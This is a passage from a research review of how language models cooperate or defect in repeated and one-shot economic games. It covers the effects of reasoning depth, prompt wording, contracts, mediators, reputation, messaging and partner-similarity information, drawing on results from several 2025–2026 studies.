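The researchers then changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better, which made it a harmony game. A player got 8 points for cooperating and 7 for defecting if its partner cooperated, and 7 and 3 if its partner defected. The older models still cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time. They often copied their partner's defections, as though they were still playing a prisoner's dilemma. The newer models cooperated every time.

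To see whether this depended on long reasoning, the researchers ran 54 more games with thinking set to its lowest level. The newer models still cooperated, except once, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 defected in round 5 against a partner that had defected four times. It hoped to use the defection "as leverage", but if the partner defected again, this would reduce Sonnet's payoff from 7 points to 3.

Most of the improvement over the older models therefore remained with little thinking, which suggests that it came from training or other differences between the generations. Six smaller open models, two of them built to think before answering, also failed to cooperate fully in the harmony game. So a thinking mode alone doesn't ensure full cooperation, even in an easy case.

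The researchers did not repeat the prisoner's dilemma with less thinking, so their results can't show how reasoning affects cooperation when a player can gain by defecting. The comparison between generations can't show this either, partly because the newer models had to explain every choice, while the older ones did so only in a separate set of games. The comparison does show that models can reason at length, even at their highest settings, and still cooperate nearly all the time with a partner that makes cooperation worthwhile.

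### Why reasoning can lead to a stable but uncooperative outcome

Kang argues theoretically that reasoning agents will eventually settle into an equilibrium. In the argument, each player assigns a probability to each rule its partner might follow and updates these probabilities after every move. At each decision, the player draws one rule at random according to the probabilities and chooses the plan that would earn the most against it over the rest of the game. Kang considers this closer to how language models behave than always choosing the best action, because their answers are partly random.

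Acting on a single guess is costly while the player is unsure, but the cost shrinks as it learns. If payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the rules have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the player expects to lose at most

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

compared with the best plan given all its beliefs. This is the chance that two independent draws would pick different rules. With probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 per cent, the limit is 0.34. With 98, 1 and 1 per cent, it is only 0.04.

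The proof assumes that the game never ends and that each player sees every move. It also assumes that the partner's true rule is on the player's list, with a starting probability above zero, and that the evidence rules out, as the game goes on, any other rule that would call for a different plan. The proof excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, in which a predictable player always does badly, but it does not exclude the prisoner's dilemma.

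Under these assumptions, play is certain to come close to an approximate equilibrium of the remaining game eventually and stay close. In an approximate equilibrium, neither player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing only its own strategy. The theorem sets no limit on how long play takes to get there, so it is little help in predicting a game of 10 or 20 rounds.

Actual models may not learn as the theorem requires. Tirapongprasert and colleagues' small DeepSeek model became less accurate about its partner as it played against tit-for-tat. Kang cites research in which language models update their beliefs roughly in line with probability theory, but that research concerns stable, repeated tasks, and a partner whose beliefs are also changing is harder to learn about.

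Even if the assumptions hold, the equilibrium may not be cooperative, because permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If both players always defect, more accurate beliefs only make them more confident in that choice. In the more general version of the theorem, players need to predict only the moves that actually occur. Two players could then defect forever without learning that either would have reciprocated the other's cooperation.

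Kang's experiments with Qwen 3.5-27B show the difference between stability and cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and none for mutual defection. A lone defector got 5 points and its partner lost 5. Every game lasted at least 200 rounds, after which each round had a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another.

The model used three procedures: answering directly with its reasoning switched off, predicting the partner's next move before acting, and planning with software that simulated later rounds. Akata and colleagues introduced the second procedure, called social chain of thought, in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*.

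In rounds 190 to 200, all three procedures produced equilibrium play in every prisoner's dilemma, but this measure counted mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. Kang therefore ran a stricter test. The prompt described a cooperative rule (cooperate, retaliate against exploitation for three rounds, then forgive) and told the model to expect its partner to follow it. The table shows how often both players were cooperating in rounds 190 to 200. The last column covers games in which the model had to learn the payoffs from noisy results.

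| Procedure | Payoffs stated | Payoffs learned |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0% | 0% |
| Social chain of thought | 0% | 15.0% |
| Planning over later rounds | 99.5% | 72.7% |

When the payoffs were stated, writing out a prediction of the partner's next move did not raise cooperation. The players lost many points by not cooperating, because the games lasted 203 rounds on average and steady mutual cooperation would have earned each player 609 points. A calculation like the one for Axelrod's payoffs shows that a player who knew these figures would have reason to try grim trigger instead of always defecting if there was even a 1 per cent chance that its partner was also following grim trigger.

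Planning over later rounds made cooperation possible, but the prompt had already specified which equilibrium the players should expect. The experiment therefore shows that a model can carry out a cooperative plan when it has software help and favourable beliefs about its partner, but not that planning would lead two models to adopt those beliefs by themselves.

### Why the experiments disagree

The most useful comparisons vary how much the same model reasons. The table shows the cooperation rate, in per cent, with less and more reasoning. For o3-mini, it instead shows the share of tokens contributed at low and high effort, and the high-effort figure comes from a single game.

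| Experiment and model | Game and partner | Less, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado, Qwen3-30B | One prisoner's dilemma decision | 100, 0 |
| Li and Shirado, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | One prisoner's dilemma decision | 100, 96 |
| Liu and colleagues, average of seven models | Four repeated games in self-play, 80-round window | 60, 50 |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o3-mini | 15-round public goods game in self-play | 46, 63 |
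| Affonso, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ten games, mostly of ten rounds, with mixed partners | 39.8, 39.3 |
| Affonso, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ten games, mostly of ten rounds, with mixed partners | 28.5, 26.5 |

DeepSeek's R1 cooperated less than V3 in Li and Shirado's single decisions but more in Affonso's repeated games, where its extra cooperation came after a partner had defected. The results may differ because a single decision gives a model no earlier moves to respond to, so it can't reveal that kind of forgiveness. Reasoning can still do harm in repeated games, though, as Llama-3.3-70B's collapse in Liu and colleagues' trust game shows.

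The partner's strategy can affect cooperation even more than repetition does. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, the same three reasoning models cooperated 73.5 points more with generous scripts than with extortionate ones. An experimenter could therefore make them look very cooperative or very selfish by testing them with only one kind of partner. A generous script also keeps rewarding cooperation after a model has defected, which a copy of the model may not do. High cooperation with such a script is therefore weak evidence that two models would cooperate with each other.

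What models were told about a game's length explains less of the difference in cooperation than one might expect. Many models cooperated until close to the end of games with a known length. Groups of o1 players rarely cooperated even when no end was stated, though they had no clear reason to expect a long game.

Even the same model can behave very differently across experiments. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 94 per cent of its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game and always cooperated in Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma at the longest history window, but it cooperated only 19.9 per cent of the time in Affonso's games. Hostile partners can't explain this low rate, because the model cooperated less often after its partner had cooperated (14.3 per cent of rounds) than after a defection (22.2 per cent). The experiments differed in payoffs, horizon and wording, any of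 which could have contributed.

### How much wording alone can change

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested how sensitive a repeated prisoner's dilemma is to its wording. They used Axelrod's payoffs and ran 30 ten-round games in each condition, mainly with GPT-5.2. Every prompt described the player as strategic and aiming to maximise its payoff. The three versions presented this description as a prose paragraph, a bullet list or a table.

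Against a script that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with the prose. A cooperator earns 3 points a round against this script and a defector earns 5, so the model always cooperated after reading the prose and always defected after reading the table. With the bullet list, it earned 1.46 points a round less than with the table, so it must have defected in about 27 per cent of rounds.

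The bullet list had a much larger effect when two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other. They cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the prose. Each copy's defections can provoke the other, so a small difference in the opening moves can grow into a large one.

The size of the format effect depended on the model, so testing only one model could miss it. The largest gap between formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

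Ye and colleagues also changed how the prompt described the game. Calling the two actions "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" raised cooperation compared with standard game-theory wording, although the payoffs for each outcome were the same. Between copies of GPT-5.2, these labels also raised the average payoff. Presenting the history as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics, changed most cooperation rates by less than 10 points.

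Ye and colleagues' software recorded a defection if the model gave an unreadable answer twice, which could have exaggerated some effects. They do not report how often this happened. A similar rule made Kimi K2 Thinking look uncooperative in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's first analysis. Affonso instead excluded unreadable answers, which made up less than 1 per cent of the total.

Wording doesn't invalidate an experiment that uses the same prompt with reasoning on and off, but the result may hold only for that prompt. In self-play, GPT-5.2 must have cooperated at least 76 per cent of the time with the prose description and at most 24 per cent with the bullet list. More reasoning could therefore lower cooperation a great deal with the prose description but hardly at all with the bullet list, where an increase would be easier to detect. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with several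 wordings to find out whether an effect of reasoning is general. Affonso planned to vary the cover stories and stated goals but did not run these tests at scale.

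## What restores cooperation between reasoning models?

Seeing what makes models stop defecting can show why they defected. If they cooperate once they have signed an enforceable contract, they were already able to cooperate but had no incentive to. Models that need only a message from their partner lacked assurance that the partner would cooperate too. *CoopEval*, an April 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, is the widest comparison of such remedies. It changed the rules of four dilemmas so that selfish players could gain by cooperating.

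### Four dilemmas played once

These are the prisoner's dilemma, public goods game, traveler's dilemma and trust game that Liu and colleagues used, except that some payoffs are scaled differently. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0.

The trust game's uneven payoffs come from a story in which an investor has already put $1 into a partner's business and decides whether to add another $4. The business quadruples the money, and the partner either splits the proceeds or keeps them.

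Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 3 Flash in two settings, with medium reasoning and answering directly. They also tested two ordinary models, GPT-4o and a version of Qwen3-30B, which wrote a chain of thought on request. They had every model play every other model and a copy of itself, and prompted each one to maximise its own points.

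All the models except GPT-4o defected nearly every time when they played a game only once. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about 20 per cent of the time in the public goods game. Gemini 3 Flash defected whether its reasoning was on or off, unlike the ordinary models from 2024 that cooperated readily in Li and Shirado's single-decision games. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models.

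The prompt may explain part of the difference, because Li and Shirado never told their models to maximise their own points. Defection is the right answer for a model with that goal in a single round, so these results don't show a failure of reasoning. GPT-4o had the same goal and still cooperated half the time, which suggests that the newer models also pursue a stated goal more consistently.

### How each remedy changes the incentives

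The oldest remedy is to repeat the game with the same partner. In *CoopEval*, δ was 0.8 and the models saw the last three rounds. At that δ, steady cooperation against grim trigger in this prisoner's dilemma is worth 10 points and permanent defection 7.

Reputation works when partners change every round. A player that exploits someone probably won't meet its victim next, but its next partner can see the defection and refuse to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues tried a basic version that showed the partner's recent rounds, and a fuller one that also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. The extra information helps a player distinguish a partner that exploited a cooperator from one that refused to be exploited.

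A mediator is a program that moves for any player that delegates to it. Both players know its rule in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player that delegates alone. The table gives the first player's points in the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates without delegating | Partner defects without delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
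| **Player delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Player defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns a point more if the partner delegates too. A player doesn't have to trust its partner, because the mediator doesn't cooperate with a defector.

A contract changes the payoffs themselves. It attaches a payment to each action and takes effect only if everyone signs. Suppose it says that any player who defects must pay the other 2 points. The payoffs then become:

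| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Player defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does. Any payment above 1 point would be enough to make cooperating the better choice, since defecting gains exactly 1 point in the original game. The contract only transfers points between the players, but the one-round calculation that led Qwen3 to defect in Jung and colleagues' games would lead it to cooperate here.

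The models had to design the contracts and mediators themselves. Each model proposed one, all of them voted, and they then played the game with the winning proposal.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium with a contract or a mediator, and with repetition or the fuller form of reputation if δ is high enough. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under every remedy, since players can refuse to sign or delegate. The theory therefore doesn't predict which remedy will work best in practice.

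### Which remedies worked

The table shows the models' average payoff on a scale where 0 per cent is what they earn if everyone defects and 100 per cent is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Remedy | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, basic | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
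| Reputation, fuller | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Contracts and mediators perform best on average, but not in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition did about as well. When Tewolde and colleagues varied δ between 0.7 and 0.9 and the history window between two and four rounds, repetition recovered between 77 and 86 per cent of the gain. Repetition beat contracts in the trust game, partly because most models were bad at writing contracts for a game with unequal roles. Only 50 to 67 per cent of their proposals made cooperation stable, compared with 83 per cent of Claude's.

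The gap is largest in the public goods game, with 33 per cent for repetition and 88 per cent for contracts. Part of this gap may arise because each player has to count on several others at once, as in Li and Shirado's groups. At δ = 0.8, cooperating in the two-player dilemma is worthwhile if there is at least a 25 per cent chance that the partner follows grim trigger. With three players, the chance must be at least 50 per cent for each of the other two. If a contract makes contributing the better move whatever the others do, players don't need to estimate these chances. The models proposed such a contract 94 per cent of the time.

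Contracts can also divide the gains badly. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points with a contract, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 points from full cooperation. With only three runs of each combination, Claude's average is very uncertain.

The only direct comparison of reasoning on and off uses Gemini 3 Flash. Under repetition, it earned 63 per cent of the possible gain with reasoning and 65 per cent without. With a mediator, it earned 87 per cent with reasoning and 85 per cent without. With contracts, it earned 106 per cent with reasoning and 114 per cent without. The contract figures exceed 100 because some of its partners paid it. These figures measure earnings, not cooperation, but there is no sign in them that reasoning stopped the model from benefiting from any of these remedies.

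Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earned more gradually replaced the others. With repetition, the average rose from 59 to 99 per cent of the possible gain. Without any remedy, the same selection eliminated the little cooperation there was. In the traveler's dilemma with repetition, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning earned the full 5 points a round against the surviving population. That score requires both players to make the highest claim every time, so the low average for repetition in that game doesn't mean that reasoning models can't sustain cooperation with suitable partners.

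### When partners change

Cooperation fell steeply when the models had to rely on a stranger's reputation. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. When a partner had just defected, the models' defection rate was usually 80 to 100 per cent. In 58 per cent of decisions in the reputation setting, the models' written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other players.

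The models also did worse as δ rose, even though a longer future should have made a good reputation more valuable. With the basic form of reputation in the prisoner's dilemma, they achieved 54 per cent of the possible gain at δ = 0.7, 41 per cent at 0.8 and 32 per cent at 0.9.

Zhu and colleagues had better results with gossip. In their giving game, no pair meets twice, but after each round the recipient posts a public message judging the giver. If the giver loses c points and the recipient gains b, a player that gives now can expect to gain b in the next round as long as its reputation holds, so giving is worthwhile if δ is at least c/b. For example, if the giver loses 1 point and the recipient gains 5, δ must be at least 0.2.

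Without gossip, only the recipient learns what the giver did, so a selfish player has no reason to give. GPT-4o mini still gave 36 per cent of the time. Gossip consistently raised cooperation. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning models followed the incentives more closely than chat models, withholding help when they would get nothing in return and giving when a reputation made it worthwhile.

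### Messages work best when there is nothing to gain by lying

Unlike contracts, messages don't need anyone to enforce them, only a channel to send them through. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) let each player send a single word before choosing. Cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 per cent among four different open models, none of which was a reasoning model.

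However, the game was a stag hunt, not a dilemma. If all four players hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare instead, the hare hunters get 3 points each and the stag hunters get nothing. A player who expects the others to hunt the stag does best by joining them, so the only obstacle is doubt about what the others will do. Hunting the stag is worthwhile if there is at least a 30 per cent chance that all three others will do so. If they choose independently, each must be about 67 per cent likely to hunt the stag. A message can make players more confident that the others will join the hunt, and its sender has no reason to lie, because a hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do. In rounds where the models cooperated, 73 per cent of the messages were the word "stag".

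A player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma gains when its partner cooperates, whether it plans to cooperate or defect, so it has an incentive to promise cooperation either way. A selfish partner should ignore the promise, and would do better by defecting even if it believed the promise. Tewolde and colleagues left non-binding talk out of their benchmark for this reason.

Madmoun and Lahlou tested a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, in a public goods game with punishment. They report one result for o1-preview, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together, in which cooperation rose from 0 to 100 per cent once the players could send messages. But the game multiplied contributions by four and shared them among four players, so each player got back everything it put in. Players lost nothing by contributing and risked punishment if they kept their tokens. The rise therefore shows that the three models could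 coordinate, but it does not show that they could resist a temptation to free-ride.

With a multiplier of 1.6, each token contributed returned only 0.4 to its owner, which makes the game a real dilemma. With messages, the four open models' contributions rose from 48 to 71 per cent, but their average payoff fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that players who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. The payoffs deserve caution because the published totals don't fit a single game length. At the higher multiplier, for example, full contribution would earn the reported 480 tokens in six rounds, but earning the reported 192 tokens without any contributions would take more than nine.

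Messages had a modest effect in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, where they helped some pairs recover from mutual defection. This fits the pattern that talk helps most when cooperation is already in each player's interest.

Enforcement can make a promise credible. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model crossed a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the right colour for each move. A player could promise to supply the chips for some of its partner's later moves in return for the same help. Reaching the goal earned 20 points and each leftover chip earned 5, so a player that had already received help could gain by keeping its own chips.

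In other conditions, the players negotiated a contract before moving, and the software automatically transferred the promised chips. Wyse and colleagues found that such contracts can produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. Their experiment doesn't compare reasoning with non-reasoning models, but it shows that models can negotiate useful terms in a game much more complicated than one defined by a payoff table.

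### Telling a model that its partner thinks alike

A contract changes the payoffs, and a message can announce an intention. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues instead changed only what the models knew about their partner. They used the one-shot prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval* and told each model that its partner's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own.

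Without this information, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o chose roughly at random. Six of the eight, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, still defected at 0 per cent similarity but switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent.

When both players intend to defect, a selfish player may switch to cooperating if its partner reasons alike, because the same reasoning may lead the partner to switch too. If b is the probability that the partner makes the same switch, and it otherwise keeps its original choice, then switching to cooperation earns an expected 2b points instead of 1, which is a gain if b is above one half. Switching from mutual cooperation to defection earns an expected b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b points instead of 2, which is a loss if b is above one half. Above that threshold, only full cooperation is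 stable. Kundu and colleagues call such a stable outcome a similarity equilibrium. At b = 0, it is an ordinary equilibrium, in which each player treats the other's choice as fixed.

The models' written calculations often followed this logic, but their assumptions about a partner that thinks differently varied. At 80 per cent similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 calculated 1.6 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. Those figures follow from assuming that a partner that thinks differently always makes the opposite choice, which moves the threshold to 75 per cent. These differences may explain some of the variation in where the models switched.

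Kundu and colleagues varied reasoning effort only for Gemini 3 Flash, using four settings from no reasoning to high. At every setting, Gemini switched from defecting to cooperating as its similarity to its partner increased. The switch was most gradual at low effort and very sharp at high effort, where Gemini defected below 50 per cent similarity and cooperated above it, in line with the formal model. More reasoning made Gemini more cooperative with a similar partner and less cooperative with a dissimilar one. They took only ten samples at each point, so small differences between settings mean little.

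This result depends on the disputed step of treating one's own choice as evidence about what a similar partner will do. Evidential decision theory allows this step, but causal decision theory doesn't, because a player's choice can't affect a partner who is choosing separately at the same time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent similarity. Its stated reasons were that defecting earns more against either move and that its partner would see this too. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of trials at 80 per cent similarity but never at 100 per cent, where its stated reason was that two identical reasoners would both defect. These two models made no arithmetic mistakes, but they treated the partner's choice as fixed, while the others treated it as tied to their own.

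Larger gains from cooperation strengthened the effect. When Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 points to 5, the formal threshold fell to 20 per cent. Under this reward and a still larger one, Gemini, DeepSeek and Google's Gemma 4 cooperated nearly every time once similarity reached 10 to 30 per cent. Adding a third player weakened the effect. Of the five models tested in the public goods game, only Gemini contributed often, and it did so only once similarity reached 60 per cent.

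The prompt's wording also mattered. When it gave the percentage by which the players differed, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero, even though the information was equivalent.

The models were also poor judges of whether the similarity score meant anything. Kundu and colleagues told them the score came either from tests of scientific knowledge, moral choices or personality, or from random dice rolls and coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the random scores as mostly meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when a random score reached 100 per cent. The other models that responded to similarity wrongly treated the random scores as evidence of it.

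When the researchers calculated real scores from the models' answers to a moral test, the players recovered 73 per cent of the possible gain. With scores from a hard knowledge test, on which the models often disagreed, they recovered 2 per cent. Kundu and colleagues rank the best of these scores above mediators, but they compare results from the prisoner's dilemma with *CoopEval*'s average over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, players recovered 83 per cent with mediators and at least 77 per cent with repetition, though the models were different.

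### What the remedies say about the causes

The success of contracts makes it unlikely that these models defect out of a fixed preference for defecting or a wish to beat their partner. The same models cooperate when cooperation earns them more, and competitiveness almost never appeared in the written reasons that Tewolde and colleagues analysed. Results with contracts and mediators reveal little else about why the models defect. A good contract makes cooperation the better move in a single round, so it works both for a player that never looks ahead and for one that misjudges its partner, and its success doesn't distinguish between these problems.

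Repetition is more informative because it leaves both problems in place. A player that considered only the current round would still defect, yet in the prisoner's dilemma repetition recovered about as much of the possible gain as contracts did. The newer models evidently consider later rounds in that game, without the reminder about total score that helped Qwen3-8B or the training on forward-looking reasoning that changed Mistral-7B. Their trouble cooperating in the public goods game and with strangers seems to come more from doubt about what the others will do. The similarity experiment partly supports this reading, since changing only what a model believed about its partner changed its choice. But in a game played once, that belief works by linking the two players' decisions, not by making the model expect a reward in later rounds.

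These experiments provide little evidence about the harm done by dwelling on past defections. Tewolde and colleagues showed models at most four past rounds, far fewer than the 80 at which cooperation collapsed in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A similar effect might explain why the fuller reputation records did worse than the basic ones, but the fuller records may just be hard to read because they nest one player's history inside another's.

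There is even less evidence on exploratory defection. GPT-4o was the only model in *CoopEval* that often justified its choices by a need to explore. It sometimes identified one action as best but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so this doesn't support the idea that longer reasoning leads to more exploratory defection.

Most of these studies also don't vary reasoning depth. Only Kundu and colleagues varied it alongside a remedy, and they did so with one model, Gemini 3 Flash, in a single round. In a repeated dilemma, an experimenter could truthfully tell two copies of a model that they are copies, give them the same goal and a δ of 0.95, and raise the effort level step by step. If cooperation rose with effort when the players knew they were copies and fell when they didn't, uncertainty about the partner would be the most likely cause of the fall.
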